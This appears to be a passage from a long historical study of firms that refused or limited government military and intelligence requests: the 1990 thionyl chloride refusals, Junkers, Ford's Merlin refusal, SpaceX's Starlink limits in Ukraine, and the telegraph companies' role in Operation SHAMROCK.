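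Mobay had a particular reason for caution, because prosecutors in Cologne were investigating its parent, Bayer, over the sale to Iran of equipment that could help make chemical weapons. The American government had spent the previous year accusing West Germany of letting such goods reach hostile states, and had leaked a story that another German manufacturer, Imhausen-Chemie, had helped Libya build a poison-gas plant. Newsweek suggested that all this might have made Mobay especially reluctant to sell, and perhaps keen to see the Americans follow their own advice. If so, Mobay refused partly to protect its reputation. Occidental also refused, although it was not under any such investigation as far as is known.

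Dow's situation in 1967 had been different in nearly all of these respects. It had no policy against such sales, and its industry had made no pledge. The administration openly defended napalm. Above all, American troops were using the product in a war, and some wrote to thank the company. In 1990 no American soldiers were waiting for binary shells, so a spokesman could call the sale unethical without seeming to abandon anyone.

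The number of willing competitors does not explain the difference. Dow's rivals had already stopped making napalm, so Dow, like Occidental and Mobay, could have refused without handing the business to a firm already in it.

### How the dispute ended

The superpowers settled the matter before the companies had to. In December 1989, President Bush proposed to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, that both countries make deep cuts in their chemical arsenals, but his administration intended to keep producing new weapons until a global ban was in force. It dropped that condition during the negotiations. According to a former American negotiator quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Accord Reducing Chemical Arms to Be Signed Today* (1990), the United States agreed to stop production, and in return the Soviets accepted that each side could keep a small part of its stockpile for the time being.

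The two presidents signed the agreement on 1 June, the day before the Army's deadline for the thionyl chloride. It would halt production only when it took effect, which officials expected in early 1991, so in principle the Army could have kept looking for the chemical through the summer and autumn.

In July the secretary of defense, Dick Cheney, removed most of the reason to do so by withdrawing the request for $74.3 million to make more of the shells the following year. He also withdrew a request for $66.7 million for a chemical bomb called Bigeye, and told the military to prepare to mothball the production lines. The Los Angeles Times article *Cheney Prepares to Halt All Chemical Weapons Output* quoted a Senate aide who thought Congress would almost certainly have cancelled the programmes if the Pentagon had not. By September the Pentagon wanted to spend the disputed $47 million on other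 things.

The companies' refusal may have made the American concession easier, since a government gives up less by agreeing to stop production that has already stalled. But there is no evidence that the negotiators considered this, and the Army's programme had other troubles. The Marquardt Company in California, which made the canisters, was behind schedule, and by the end of August it had delivered less than half of one type of canister part due under the 1988 programme. The new plant at Pine Bluff for making DC was also late. The Army had planned to finish it in October 1989, but completion slipped to the end of August 1990, and tests would run until the end of October. Even if Occidental and Mobay had delivered every pound by 2 June, the plant could not have used any of it for months.

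### Did the government ever issue an order?

The government almost certainly did not order the companies to supply thionyl chloride. In late March the Commerce Department had not directed either company to do so, and four weeks later Newsweek reported that the Pentagon was still considering compulsion. At the end of September, GAO reported that the Army was having trouble getting enough of the chemical and might be unable to use its new plant as a result. The shortage should have eased if the companies had obeyed an order over the summer. Defying one would have risked prosecution and probably made the news.

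An order after September is even less likely, because by then the Pentagon had decided to buy no shells with the 1990 money, and the Defense Production Act lapsed in October. The *Chemical Warfare* entries in the Congressional Record index for 1990 are also weak evidence against an order. They list House remarks on 28 March about the Pentagon's actions against the manufacturers and remarks on 25 July about the end of the shell and bomb programmes, but no order between those dates.

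### Held, or rescued?

Both companies kept their policy when the Army asked for the chemical and officials publicly threatened to force a sale. Neither looked for a compromise, such as selling through a middleman. The easiest exception to justify would have been one for their own government, on the grounds that the rule was meant for Libya and Iraq.

A sceptic would say that diplomacy spared the companies a harder decision. The public threat lasted about two months before the June agreement, and by July the Pentagon was closing the programme down. If relations with Moscow had been worse, the Commerce Department might have sent an order, and the executives would have had to choose between their policy and a possible criminal conviction. Most firms would presumably have complied under protest. The companies' refusal is no evidence of what they would have done if they had received such an order.

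But the sceptic's account leaves out the government's hesitation. Officials believed in March that they had the legal power to compel a sale, and the Army had run out of the chemical two months earlier, so they could have acted well before the summit. The most likely reason for the delay is that an order would have embarrassed the administration, which was asking the rest of the world to stop selling the same substance for the same purpose. The companies had chosen a limit that the government could not easily attack in public, and this gave them enough time to hold out until the agreement.

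Refusing also probably cost the two companies little money. Thionyl chloride had a large civilian market, and 80 tons for a programme with an uncertain future was unlikely to matter much to either company. Dow's napalm contract had been small too, so the sums involved can't explain why Dow supplied the military and the others refused.

Two years later Congress made it harder for officials to compel such a sale. Under an amendment of October 1992, only the president, or a cabinet-level official whom the president has chosen for the purpose, can authorise an order under Title I of the Defense Production Act that would make a private firm help produce chemical or biological weapons. The Commerce Department could therefore no longer force a chemical company to supply a nerve-gas programme on its own authority. The text does not mention Occidental or Mobay, and Congress may have had other reasons.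 Since 2012 the secretary of defense has held this power and may not delegate it, so the head of the department that wanted the gas can approve such an order.

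## Aircraft and satellite makers: Junkers, Ford and SpaceX

Occidental and Mobay refused the US Army under stated company policies. At Junkers, Ford and SpaceX, the limits depended much more on one man. Hugo Junkers, a German aircraft designer, lost his company to the Nazi state between 1933 and 1935. In 1940 Henry Ford refused to build aircraft engines for Britain, but two years later his company was building heavy bombers. Elon Musk's SpaceX has tried to keep its Starlink satellite internet service out of some weapons in Ukraine, while selling a separate service to the US military.

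### What Junkers refused

Hugo Junkers built the first practical all-metal aeroplane in 1915. Byers (2002), in *Power and Initiative in Twentieth Century Germany*, used the firm's archive to trace its dealings with three German regimes. Junkers built military aircraft under the first two and offered his services to the third, Hitler's. The state did take his company, but the popular account that he lost everything because he refused to help Hitler rearm is wrong.

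During the First World War Junkers resisted the German army's attempts to change his designs, until officials forced him into an unhappy merger with his rival Anthony Fokker. After the war the Treaty of Versailles restricted aircraft manufacture in Germany. In 1922 Junkers agreed to make aircraft at Fili, outside Moscow, with secret money from the German army. His contract with the Soviet government called for a plant that could produce 300 aircraft and 450 engines a year. The Soviets ordered 100 two-seat military planes that December. Two years later they had received only 73, all of which fell short of the promised performance. The venture drained the company's finances, and by the end of 1925 the company was insolvent.

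Junkers disliked working for the state. In his diary in May 1920, he listed the drawbacks of government help, including the wasted time, the jealousy of other firms and the "extremely irritating" conditions. He thought military requirements held back research, and he dreamed of a worldwide network of airlines. Yet in 1931, when the company was short of cash, he wrote that it must put the highest value on good relations with the army. On 13 February 1933, two weeks after Hitler became chancellor, Hermann Göring told Junkers of plans for a massive expansion of military aviation, and Junkers declared himself ready to serve.

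Hugo Junkers resisted handing over his patents without what he considered fair payment, removing employees whom the new regime called security risks, and selling his majority shareholdings. If he had a limit, it concerned who directed the company's research and who owned the results, and it did not rule out any weapon. He was acting partly on principle, since he argued that only free research served the country, and partly to protect his property.

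### How the state took the company

Junkers's aircraft business was in trouble before the Nazis came to power. Time's *Aeronautics* reported that it had assets of $5,236,000 against liabilities of $3,094,000, but the assets were frozen and it had suspended debt payments. In November 1932 Junkers sold his original business, which made water heaters, to Bosch. He still owned the patents and most of the aircraft and engine companies. He had agreed to let those companies use the patents but was stalling over the transfer.

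Military planners particularly wanted the patents because they hoped to pool every militarily useful aviation patent so that several manufacturers could mass-produce the same designs. On 10 March 1933 Erhard Milch, a former Junkers employee who now worked under Göring, demanded a quick settlement and the removal of the suspect staff. Junkers refused. On 23 March police arrested three of his colleagues, including his son-in-law, and accused them of trying to set up communist cells at the works. Junkers resigned from all his management posts on 7 April. Three weeks later Milch let the local prosecutor extend a treason inquiry to Junkers's son Klaus, and the police restricted Junkers's travel. He signed over the patents on 2 June.

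The air ministry confirmed ten days later that it would place large orders with the company, but it still wanted Junkers out. Officials remembered Fili and doubted that the existing leadership could manage mass production. At a meeting on 3 October, legal experts warned Milch that a treason charge had no valid basis, but he went ahead. Police arrested Junkers, who was 74, in Bavaria on 17 October and took him to Dessau, where the prosecutor and the head of the chamber of commerce were waiting at eight in the evening. Junkers asked whether there was any point in negotiating, since this was really a "diktat". The head of the chamber denied this but said criminal proceedings would start in the morning if they did not reach an agreement that night. By two in the morning, Junkers had agreed to give up 51 per cent of the shares.

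He fought for the rest. In February 1934 police confined him to the Alpine village of Bayrischzell and cut his telephone line. That summer the Reich Supreme Court refused to hear the treason case for lack of evidence, which seemed to invalidate the October agreement. The air ministry responded by getting the law changed so that aircraft makers needed its permission to operate and the state could take over private firms for "reasonable compensation".

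Junkers died on 3 February 1935. In April his widow sold the family's remaining shares for nine million marks, and the patents and licences for another three and a half million. The Deutsches Museum's guide to the company's papers, *FA 043 Junkers-Werke Teilbestand Propaganda Juprop* (2023), dates the expropriation to 1933, when the family lost control of the company, though it kept a minority stake until 1935. By 1938 the state-owned company employed more than 43,000 people. The Stuka dive bomber, probably the best-known aircraft to carry Junkers's name, appeared after his removal.

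The state overrode Junkers's limit by removing him. It would hardly have treated a pacifist better, because Milch's methods worked whatever an owner's reason for refusing. Once Junkers had gone, nobody was in a position to defend his rule about research. The new chairman, Heinrich Koppenberg, immediately began converting the workshops to mass production, and within months they looked very different.

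The events of 1932 are a better guide to what a democracy might do to a reluctant supplier than the arrests and invented treason charges, because Germany was still a republic then. The transport ministry was a major creditor of the company as well as a source of subsidies and orders. It suspended payments in March, and by May Junkers had lost control of aircraft production. A firm that owes its government money, or depends on it for most of its sales, can lose the freedom to refuse its demands even when there is no threat of prosecution.

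### Ford's pledge and the First World War

Henry Ford had no such money troubles. When Junkers visited Detroit in 1924 seeking investors in a transatlantic airline, Ford showed little interest, though he could easily have afforded to invest. He and his family owned all of the Ford Motor Company, so he could refuse a government contract without asking shareholders or lenders.

In 1915, with Europe at war and the United States neutral, Ford said he would rather burn down his factory than supply cars for military use. He promised $1 million to campaign against war preparations. James Couzens, who had run the company's business side since its early days, resigned that October over Ford's anti-war publicity. In December Ford chartered a liner, the *Oscar II*, and sailed to Norway with peace campaigners who hoped to arrange mediation. He fell ill and went home within weeks. Despite Ford's pledge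 not to supply cars for military use, his English subsidiary was supplying vehicles to the British army during this period.

Ford gave up the pledge before his country entered the war. In February 1917, when the United States broke off relations with Germany, he offered to give the government use of his factory if war came and to run it "without one cent of profit". Congress declared war in April. The company made vehicles, naval patrol boats and 3,950 Liberty aircraft engines, nearly a fifth of all the Liberty engines built. There is no record that Ford returned his profits. DuPont, by contrast, wrote its one-dollar fee into a contract, so the company was bound by it.

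When Ford reversed himself in 1917, he distinguished between a foreign quarrel and a war that his own elected government had joined. Many pacifists made the same distinction, so his reversal was not necessarily hypocritical. But in 1915 he had promised too much, speaking as if he would refuse anyone, and he introduced the exception only when he needed it.

### The Merlin engines

Ford opposed war again in the 1920s and 1930s. By the spring of 1940 he was willing to arm his own country, and offered to build 1,000 aeroplanes a day if the government let him do it his way. France was collapsing, and Britain urgently needed the Rolls-Royce Merlin, the engine in its Spitfire and Hurricane fighters.

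The Treasury secretary, Henry Morgenthau, had already asked Chrysler to build the Merlin. According to *Packard Builds the Rolls-Royce Merlin* (McCutcheon, 2026), a history based on Army Air Corps records, Chrysler's staff examined a Merlin and concluded that designing a new engine would be quicker. Chrysler refused on engineering grounds and set no limit on future work. Morgenthau then looked for another manufacturer.

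Henry Ford's son Edsel, the company's president, discussed the engines with William Knudsen, who ran production for President Roosevelt's defence commission. Edsel and the company's production chief, Charles Sorensen, apparently had Henry's approval. On 12 June, according to *This Day In History*, Edsel telephoned Knudsen to confirm that the company would build 9,000 Merlins, 6,000 for the Royal Air Force and 3,000 for the US Army.

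Within two weeks Henry Ford had overruled his son. Time's *Business* reported that he would manufacture only for American "Defense", not for Britain. On 25 June the commission announced that it had cancelled the negotiations because of his refusal. The same day, an Air Corps general telegraphed that the US order alone was too small to justify starting production.

The deal had other problems. Colonel Oliver Echols, who was handling it for the Air Corps, had complained on 24 June that the army was buying "without the slightest idea as to what we are trying to buy". He did not know whether Ford was supposed to build engines for the British. Ford wanted the government to pay about $23 million for tools, on top of $43.5 million for the army's 3,000 engines, and to cover whatever the final cost turned out to be. The company would guarantee only that its engines matched the drawings. These proposed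 terms put nearly all the financial risk on the government, so Ford had little commercial reason to back out. The problems therefore do not suggest that it used the British as a pretext for leaving a bad deal.

The refusal is harder to defend as a consistent stand against foreign wars. *Aero Engines* (1940), a report in New Zealand's Wairarapa Times-Age, quoted Knudsen as saying that Ford's British interests already had a contract to make Rolls-Royce engines. Knudsen had hoped that this experience would speed up production in America. Ford's factory in Manchester eventually built around 34,000 Merlin engines, while its German subsidiary made trucks for the German army. Henry Ford had also accepted a medal from Hitler's government in 1938, and critics suspected that he simply did not want to help Britain. In practice, his limit applied only to his American factories and one type of customer.

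### Packard takes the order

Knudsen offered the contract to the Packard Motor Car Company, another Detroit car maker. Its president, Max Gilman, spoke of spending $30 million on retooling, hiring 14,000 men and making 840 engines a month within 15 months, according to Time's *Manufacturing*. Britain was ready to pay for the new plant and supply the machine tools, according to Aircraft Production's *Packard-Built Merlins* (1943). Packard signed the British contract on 3 September 1940, the date recorded on the back of Detroit Public Library's photograph *Man signing contract between the British government and the Packard Motor Car*.

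Ford's refusal thus delayed the contract by about ten weeks, and perhaps less, given the confusion that Echols described. Packard ran its first Merlin in August 1941 and eventually built more than 55,000 of them. McCutcheon judges Packard's engine to have been at least as good as the original. Ford kept his limit that summer, and the government had no need to fight him over the order because Packard was willing to build the engines Britain needed.

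### From engines to bombers

Ford soon had plenty of war work that he considered acceptable. In the autumn of 1940 the company took an order to build Pratt & Whitney aircraft engines for the US Army. In January 1941 Sorensen visited the Consolidated aircraft plant in San Diego, which was building the B-24, a four-engined bomber, and became convinced that Ford could build it on an assembly line. Construction of a huge factory at Willow Run, near Detroit, began that spring. The United States was still at peace, but a long-range bomber was much harder to describe as "defence" than an engine was.

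In March 1941 Congress passed the Lend-Lease Act, which let the government buy weapons and pass them to Britain and other countries. Ford's rule against supplying the British then meant little in practice. He could sell only to the US government, but it decided who flew the aircraft, and the Royal Air Force received many B-24s. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the distinction between American defence and a foreign war disappeared. Willow Run completed its first bomber in September 1942. By the end of the war it had produced 8,685, including those shipped as kits, and at its peak in 1944 it produced about one an hour.

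| Date | What Ford still refused | What he had accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1915 | All military orders | Nothing at his American factories |
| 1917 | Profit from the war, or so he said | Vehicles, boats and engines for US forces |
| June 1940 | Arms for Britain from his American factories | Engines for US defence |
| 1941 to 1942 | Nothing of importance | Bombers that Washington could send to its allies |

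Ford first refused all war orders, then only foreign ones, and finally dropped the limit altogether. No official had to compel him. From September 1940 a new conscription law allowed the president to take over plants that refused defence orders, but Ford was already accepting those. He was old, his country was preparing for war, his son and senior managers wanted the work, and his remaining rule against foreign war orders no longer kept his products from anyone.

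### Starlink in Ukraine

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Two days later a Ukrainian minister publicly asked Musk for help, and SpaceX switched on Starlink there the same day. The service uses thousands of satellites in low orbit and small dishes on the ground, so it can keep working after an army has destroyed cables and phone masts. SpaceX did not charge Ukraine at first, but by June 2023 the Pentagon was paying for the service.

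In Starlink's terms of service, SpaceX said that the service was not designed or intended for use in "offensive or defensive weaponry". It also warned that modifying the equipment for military users could bring it under American arms-export rules. The wording described the product's purpose without plainly forbidding any use. It also protected a commercial interest, since SpaceX sells the service in about 160 countries and export controls would make that much harder. But SpaceX went further than its terms when it tried to keep Ukraine's drones off its network, which no law required it to do.

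Ukraine's army soon depended on Starlink dishes for ordinary communications, and then began to guide drones with them. At the end of January 2023 Musk said that SpaceX was not allowing Starlink to be used for long-range drone strikes. On 8 February Gwynne Shotwell, the company's president, told a conference in Washington that Starlink was "never meant to be weaponized". She accepted that soldiers would use it to communicate, but objected to offensive uses. She told reporters that SpaceX could limit the use of Starlink with drones and had already done so, but did not explain how.

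Shotwell's distinction is hard to apply on a battlefield. An artillery unit can use the same connection to call for an ambulance and to receive the coordinates of its next target. A drone that only takes photographs may still help someone aim a gun. A terminal's location and speed help SpaceX identify a long-range drone, but they don't show what a message is for. Ukrainian forces continued to mount terminals on bomber drones and unmanned boats.

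Musk's stated reason for the restriction was unrelated to export rules: he said SpaceX would not enable an escalation that might lead to a third world war. Ukrainians replied that they were defending themselves against an invasion, and that a private company should not decide how far they could strike back. Both arguments have some force. A supplier is entitled to care about what its product does, but an army that has built its communications around a single network cannot easily replace it during a war. Ukraine had no substitute for Starlink comparable to the one Britain found in Packard in 1940.

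### What happened off Crimea

The best-known episode is also the most often misreported. In September 2022 Ukraine sent explosive naval drones towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, and the drones lost their connection. A year later Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk reported that Musk had secretly told engineers to turn off coverage near the Crimean coast, leaving the drones to wash ashore. Newspapers and broadcasters around the world repeated this account.

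Isaacson corrected the account within days. Coverage near Crimea had never been on. The Ukrainians had thought it was, and when they discovered the mistake they asked Musk to turn it on for the attack. He refused, saying that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. He later added that American sanctions barred the company from offering service in Crimea without the US government's permission.

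In the corrected account, Musk declined to extend the service for an attack, which was consistent with SpaceX's published terms. Cutting the connection during an operation would have been a much more active intervention, against a customer who was relying on it.

Musk may have ordered a real shutdown elsewhere. Reuters reported in July 2025 that in late September 2022 he had ordered engineers to cut coverage in areas including parts of Kherson, in southern Ukraine, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, and that troops lost communications. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. If Reuters was right, Musk went well beyond a limit on weapons, because he also cut off the ordinary military communications that Shotwell later called acceptable.

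### Starshield

SpaceX announced Starshield, a service for governments, in December 2022, two months before Shotwell's speech. SpaceX adapted it from Starlink and added functions such as reconnaissance, missile warning and target tracking. Its main customers are the US Space Force, the Space Development Agency, which builds military satellite networks, and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites. The government decides how to use what it buys through Starshield, so Musk no longer has to approve each operation. SpaceX can still say that Starlink, its consumer product, is not a weapon.

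According to Reuters, SpaceX signed a $1.8 billion contract to build spy satellites in 2021, before the invasion of Ukraine. The company had therefore never promised to stay out of military work, and its limit applied only to Starlink.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the two services apart. Starlink had 13.6 million subscribers in September 2026, many of them in countries that do not want to be involved in an American war. If its ordinary terminals guided missiles, an enemy would have a better argument for attacking the satellites, and foreign governments would have more reason to ban the service. Separate contracts also make it clearer who is responsible for a strike.

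The separation between Starlink and Starshield is partly nominal, however. The Space Force's first Starshield contract, signed in September 2023 and worth up to $70 million, provided the service over the existing Starlink satellites. The military had different terms and terminals, but its data could travel through the same network as civilian traffic. Tracking targets is also about as close as an unarmed satellite can come to being a weapon.

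SpaceX changed the purpose of its controls even on Starlink itself. Russian troops had been obtaining terminals through middlemen, and by January 2026 Ukraine was finding them on Russian attack drones. SpaceX and Ukraine's defence ministry responded with speed restrictions and a list of approved terminals. Ukraine's army could register its terminals, and SpaceX disconnected unregistered ones. In 2023 SpaceX had been trying to allow Starlink's use for communication but not for attacks. The 2026 list instead limited service to authorised users, which is easier to enforce and much more useful to Ukraine.

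SpaceX has since moved closer to making weapons. In February 2026 it acquired xAI, Musk's artificial intelligence company. Later that month Bloomberg reported that SpaceX and xAI were competing in a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop software that would turn spoken commands into instructions for swarms of autonomous drones. Musk had signed a 2015 open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, but he did so personally, and the letter did not bind SpaceX. Still, the reported contest entry makes Starlink's terms look even less like a general objection to arms.

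### Overridden, dropped and moved

The military got most of what it wanted from all three companies, but the consequences for their owners differed greatly. Junkers lost his company, while Ford lost an order he did not want and later took a much larger one. SpaceX lost almost nothing, because it could sell the barred use under another name. A company that can afford to develop a second product will probably find that the most attractive option, and it can keep the original promise on its website while doing so.

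Because one man controlled each company, he could refuse a request quickly. Henry Ford undid in days what his son and Knudsen had spent weeks arranging, and Musk could refuse Ukraine's request without a board vote. But one-man control also meant that nobody else was in place to defend the company's limits. Ford's managers had wanted the war work all along, so nobody inside the company was likely to hold him to his old position. At Junkers in Dessau, the state had to break the resistance of only one owner.

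Because Starlink had no substitute, Ukraine could not take its order elsewhere, and Musk's refusal to provide service off Crimea had an effect that Ford's refusal in 1940 never had. The lack of a substitute also gave governments a strong reason to want a service whose use they controlled. Starshield met that demand without a confrontation because SpaceX had agreed in advance that the customer would set the rules for the military product. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026, by contrast, began when Anthropic would not remove its restrictions.

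## Telegraph companies and Operation SHAMROCK, 1945 to 1975

From 1945 to 1975, three telegraph companies secretly gave US intelligence agencies copies of most international telegrams leaving the United States. The Army ran the programme, codenamed SHAMROCK, until the new National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, took it over in 1952. Unlike Henry Ford and Elon Musk, who had set their own limits, the telegraph companies had a legal duty to keep their customers' messages secret. The government asked them to break that duty in peacetime and never got the law changed to allow it.

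### Wartime censorship and section 605

During the Second World War, censorship laws gave military censors access to all international telegrams, and the censors passed copies of useful foreign messages to military intelligence. Three companies, ITT, RCA and Western Union, carried almost all of this traffic. The arrangement was due to end with the war, when the companies would return to the ordinary rule in section 605 of the Communications Act of 1934.

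Section 605 barred anyone who helped send or receive an interstate or foreign message from revealing its contents, or even its existence, to outsiders. The Department of Justice (1977) explained in a review of possible prosecutions that the ban applied to telegraph staff even though they had received the message lawfully. A company could hand over a message in response to a court subpoena or "on demand of other lawful authority".

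No court before 1945 had read that last exception to cover anything but formal legal process, such as a regulator's subpoena, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *Interception of International Telecommunications by the National Security Agency*. The companies also did not rely on the exception for the Army's request.

Section 605 was a legal duty, not strictly a self-imposed limit. Only Congress or the courts could release a telegraph company from it, whereas managers can drop a voluntary limit whenever they like. The law also made refusal easier, because a company could tell an official that his request was illegal without claiming to know better than the Army what the country needed.

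In August 1945, however, the government that was supposed to enforce the rule wanted the companies to break it secretly. Customers' privacy then depended on whether the companies would refuse, much as it would have under a voluntary limit. If a company followed the rule mainly because it feared being taken to court, legal protection might be enough to persuade it to break the rule.

Western Union may have handed over messages in peacetime before the Army asked it to in 1945. Herbert Yardley, who ran a codebreaking office for the State and War Departments from 1919 to 1929, told his publisher that the presidents of Western Union and another company, Postal Telegraph, had agreed to supply him with cablegrams. But an Army history suggests that his office never found a satisfactory source.

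### August 1945

The Church Committee, a Senate committee that investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976, pieced together the negotiations from Army documents. It published its account in *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans* (1976).

On 18 August, four days after Japan surrendered, the Army sent two representatives to New York to ask the companies for permission to photograph all foreign government telegrams entering, leaving or crossing the United States. They went first to ITT, where an official "very definitely and finally refused". A Western Union vice-president then agreed to cooperate unless the attorney general ruled the copying illegal.

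On 21 August the Army's representatives returned to ITT and met a vice-president. They suggested that ITT would not want to be "the only non-cooperative company". He decided to reconsider, and spoke to ITT's president the same day. The president agreed to take part if the attorney general decided the programme was not illegal. The representatives also met RCA's president that day. He was willing to help, but withheld his final approval until he heard from the attorney general.

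ITT's "final" refusal lasted three days at most. It may never have been company policy, since it came from one official and his superiors reversed it as soon as they considered the matter. Still, the only new argument recorded between the refusal and the reversal is the warning that ITT would be alone in refusing.

The warning made the other companies sound more committed than they were. Western Union had given only a conditional yes, and RCA's president may not yet have met the Army's representatives. The committee's investigator later wrote that ITT gave way after hearing that both competitors' presidents had agreed. All three companies had the same legal doubts. If they had discussed them with each other, they might have refused together, as Occidental and Mobay both did in 1990.

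ITT's refusal would also have mattered more than Ford's did in 1940. Packard could build the engines that Ford would not, but no other company could supply ITT's telegrams, because each held only its own customers' messages. The Army would have had to do without them or get them another way. The pressure on ITT must therefore have come from the prospect of being the only company to refuse. It would have had to explain why it was less willing than its competitors to help the Army, and its executives may have felt safer breaking the law if their competitors did too.

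### The search for legal cover

During those three days the companies consulted their lawyers, who all advised against taking part. The Army had favourable opinions from its own chief lawyer and the Navy's, but the executives feared that these would not stand up in a civil court. They also feared that the communications workers' union, which had often reported minor breaches of the federal rules, might expose a much bigger one.

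The executives were apparently willing to overrule their lawyers if the attorney general, Tom Clark, would protect them from the consequences. The Church Committee found no document showing that he promised this in 1945. ITT and Western Union had nevertheless begun supplying telegrams by 1 September, and RCA by 9 October.

The following March, an Army officer forwarding letters of appreciation for Western Union and RCA wrote that both had put themselves in "precarious positions" because nobody had established that the operation was legal. Only two or three people in each of those companies knew about it.

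By 1947 the companies wanted assurances from the president as well as from the attorney general and the secretary of defense. On 16 December Defense Secretary James Forrestal met Sosthenes Behn, the head of ITT, and General Harry Ingles, the president of RCA's communications company. Forrestal said he was speaking for President Truman. He told them that their help was essential to the national interest and assured them that they would not face federal prosecution, but warned that he could not bind his successors. Western Union's president did not attend and learned about the meeting in January.

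Forrestal's warning pointed to the main weakness of a promise not to prosecute. The law stays in force, so a later administration can still prosecute, and customers can still sue. DuPont had a contract that indemnified it for the plutonium work, while the telegraph companies had to rely on what a cabinet secretary told them at a private meeting.

Changing the law was the sounder remedy, and Forrestal's office tried to do so in June 1948. Its amendment to section 605 would have let agencies chosen by the president obtain foreign governments' messages. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the amendment in a closed session on 16 June, though not unanimously, and let its chairman decide whether to send it to the full Senate. Forrestal's representative then told the chairman that the department did not want "an airing of the whole matter" on the Senate floor so late in the session, and the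 bill apparently went no further.

The programme was hard to legalise because it relied on secrecy, and a public debate could have warned foreign governments that the United States was reading their telegrams. One defence official was not very worried about this because he thought the administration now had enough "ammunition" to keep the companies cooperating.

In 1949 the companies asked Forrestal's successor, Louis Johnson, for assurances, and he told them that the president and the attorney general had again approved the programme. No one the Church Committee interviewed knew of any later request. Louis Tordella, the NSA's deputy director from 1958 to 1974, believed that no president after Truman knew about the programme.

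### How the programme outlived its reasons

SHAMROCK ran for another 26 years after Johnson's assurances. When investigators questioned the companies in 1975, none could produce a written agreement with the government. No witness remembered senior executives reviewing the arrangement. The few people who knew about it were mostly middle managers, who kept it going, assuming it had been valid when it began.

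Britt Snider, the committee's lawyer on the case, recalls in *Unlucky SHAMROCK*, his memoir of the inquiry, that the government found important files only months after the hearings. The files showed that the companies' top managers had dealt with the programme for at least four years, which made him doubt that the companies had kept no records.

Keeping the programme secret also meant that the government got more telegrams than it had asked for. Sidney Sparks, the RCA executive who arranged the details, rejected a plan to tap the company's overseas lines as unworkable, and he did not want RCA's employees to sort the messages. He told a House subcommittee that if RCA had made special connections to particular customers' lines, "everybody and his brother" would have known what it was doing. He therefore let the Army have the punched paper tapes of all RCA's international messages, on the unwritten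 understanding that Army staff would pick out only certain foreign ones.

ITT also handed over nearly everything. Western Union supplied only selected foreign traffic and insisted that its own staff operate the camera and handle the messages. RCA and ITT therefore dropped their limit, while Western Union narrowed it. Western Union's terms suggest that the other two could have asked for more protection for their customers and still satisfied the Army.

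For years the quantity of paper gave Americans some protection. One former NSA official remembered "miles and miles and miles" of punched tape. People sorted it by hand, and several witnesses thought there was far too much to select messages by their content.

RCA began storing messages on magnetic tape in the early 1960s. By 1964 the NSA could search RCA's traffic by computer, and ITT started using magnetic tape at about the same time or soon after. NSA couriers borrowed the tapes, copied them and returned them the same day.

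The computer could pick out the telegrams of anyone on the NSA's "watch list", which contained names supplied by other government agencies. From the early 1960s, the list included Americans, and starting in 1967, the NSA expanded it to cover people active in the anti-war and civil rights movements. In the last two or three years of SHAMROCK, NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month. That total includes foreign messages, so it does not show how many Americans' telegrams they read.

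The companies had agreed to supply foreign traffic for intelligence. The new technology let the government do much more with the tapes it was already receiving, and the companies had never agreed to the new searches of their customers' messages. The 1948 amendment would not have authorised those searches either, since it covered only the messages of foreign governments.

None of the companies asked what the NSA was taking from the tapes, and the NSA did not tell them. The NSA employee who managed the programme from 1952 to 1970 met company officials only twice, both times briefly. The CIA had a much smaller role but was more cautious. In 1966 it rented a Manhattan office, disguised as a television tape business, where the NSA could copy the tapes. It withdrew in 1973 because its general counsel was worried about CIA operations inside the United States.

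If a written agreement had limited the NSA to foreign governments' telegrams, the agency would have had to either ask for new terms before searching for Americans or knowingly break the old ones. The agreement would not have guaranteed an honest answer from the NSA. An annual review by each company's lawyers might also have led the companies to question the arrangement when the tapes changed.

### Western Union International finds the copying machine

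A new company, Western Union International, took over Western Union's international business in 1963. Its executive vice-president, Thomas Greenish, described what happened next at a hearing on 3 March 1976, recorded in the House Subcommittee on Government Information and Individual Rights' *The Interception of Non-Verbal Communications* (1976).

In 1965 Greenish learned of a microfilm machine in the company's New York operating room, which operators were using to copy foreign governments' telegrams for a government agency. They had learned to do this by word of mouth, and the best anyone could tell him was that the machine had probably been there since the war. The company gave its operators a copy of the Communications Act's rules on secrecy.

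Greenish could find no document authorising the machine. He discussed it with the company's president and other executives, who told him to ask for the government's authority and have the machine removed if there was none. The official who came to see him said he would get authority or take the machine away, and it was soon gone.

The NSA's own documents instead record that another vice-president discovered the machine in February 1968, and that the NSA's courier, when questioned, said he was from the Defense Department and did not know the basis for the arrangement. They do not show whether anyone removed the machine in either year. A separate operation, which copied the company's traffic to one foreign country, continued until 1972, when company officials discovered it too and stopped it.

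Whichever date is right, the company found it fairly easy to leave. Its executives had not taken part in the wartime arrangement or the meetings of the 1940s, and they asked a basic question that managers at RCA and ITT had stopped asking. There is no sign that the government threatened or punished them for leaving. But the NSA might have fought harder to keep RCA and ITT, because together they carried about 70 per cent of the country's international telegrams and similar messages.

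RCA and ITT continued to take part in SHAMROCK until James Schlesinger, the secretary of defense, ended it on 15 May 1975. The NSA said the programme no longer produced much valuable intelligence and that the risk of exposure had grown. The Church Committee was starting to investigate it at about the same time.

### Patriotism without payment

The companies and the NSA denied that the companies had received money or favours. The companies said they had acted purely out of patriotism. A retired RCA executive told Snider that the Army had asked for help and that this was enough for him. Tordella defended the companies, saying they had assumed the NSA wanted only foreign intelligence and had not known that it looked at Americans' telegrams.

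Snider replied that once the companies handed over the tapes, the government could use them however it wanted. He still recommended that the Church Committee keep the companies' names secret, since exposure would embarrass them, invite lawsuits and discourage other firms from helping. The committee's chief counsel, Frederick Schwarz, disagreed because the companies had a duty to protect their customers' privacy. Attorney General Edward Levi urged the committee on President Ford's behalf not to publish its report, but it voted to publish. Its chairman, Frank Church, read the report aloud, including the companies' names, on 6 November 1975.

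The companies said they were not paid, which is believable, and nobody produced evidence against it. Customers complained that the companies had given away private messages, and the lack of payment is no defense against that. Like DuPont's one-dollar fee, it is a defense only against a charge of profiteering.

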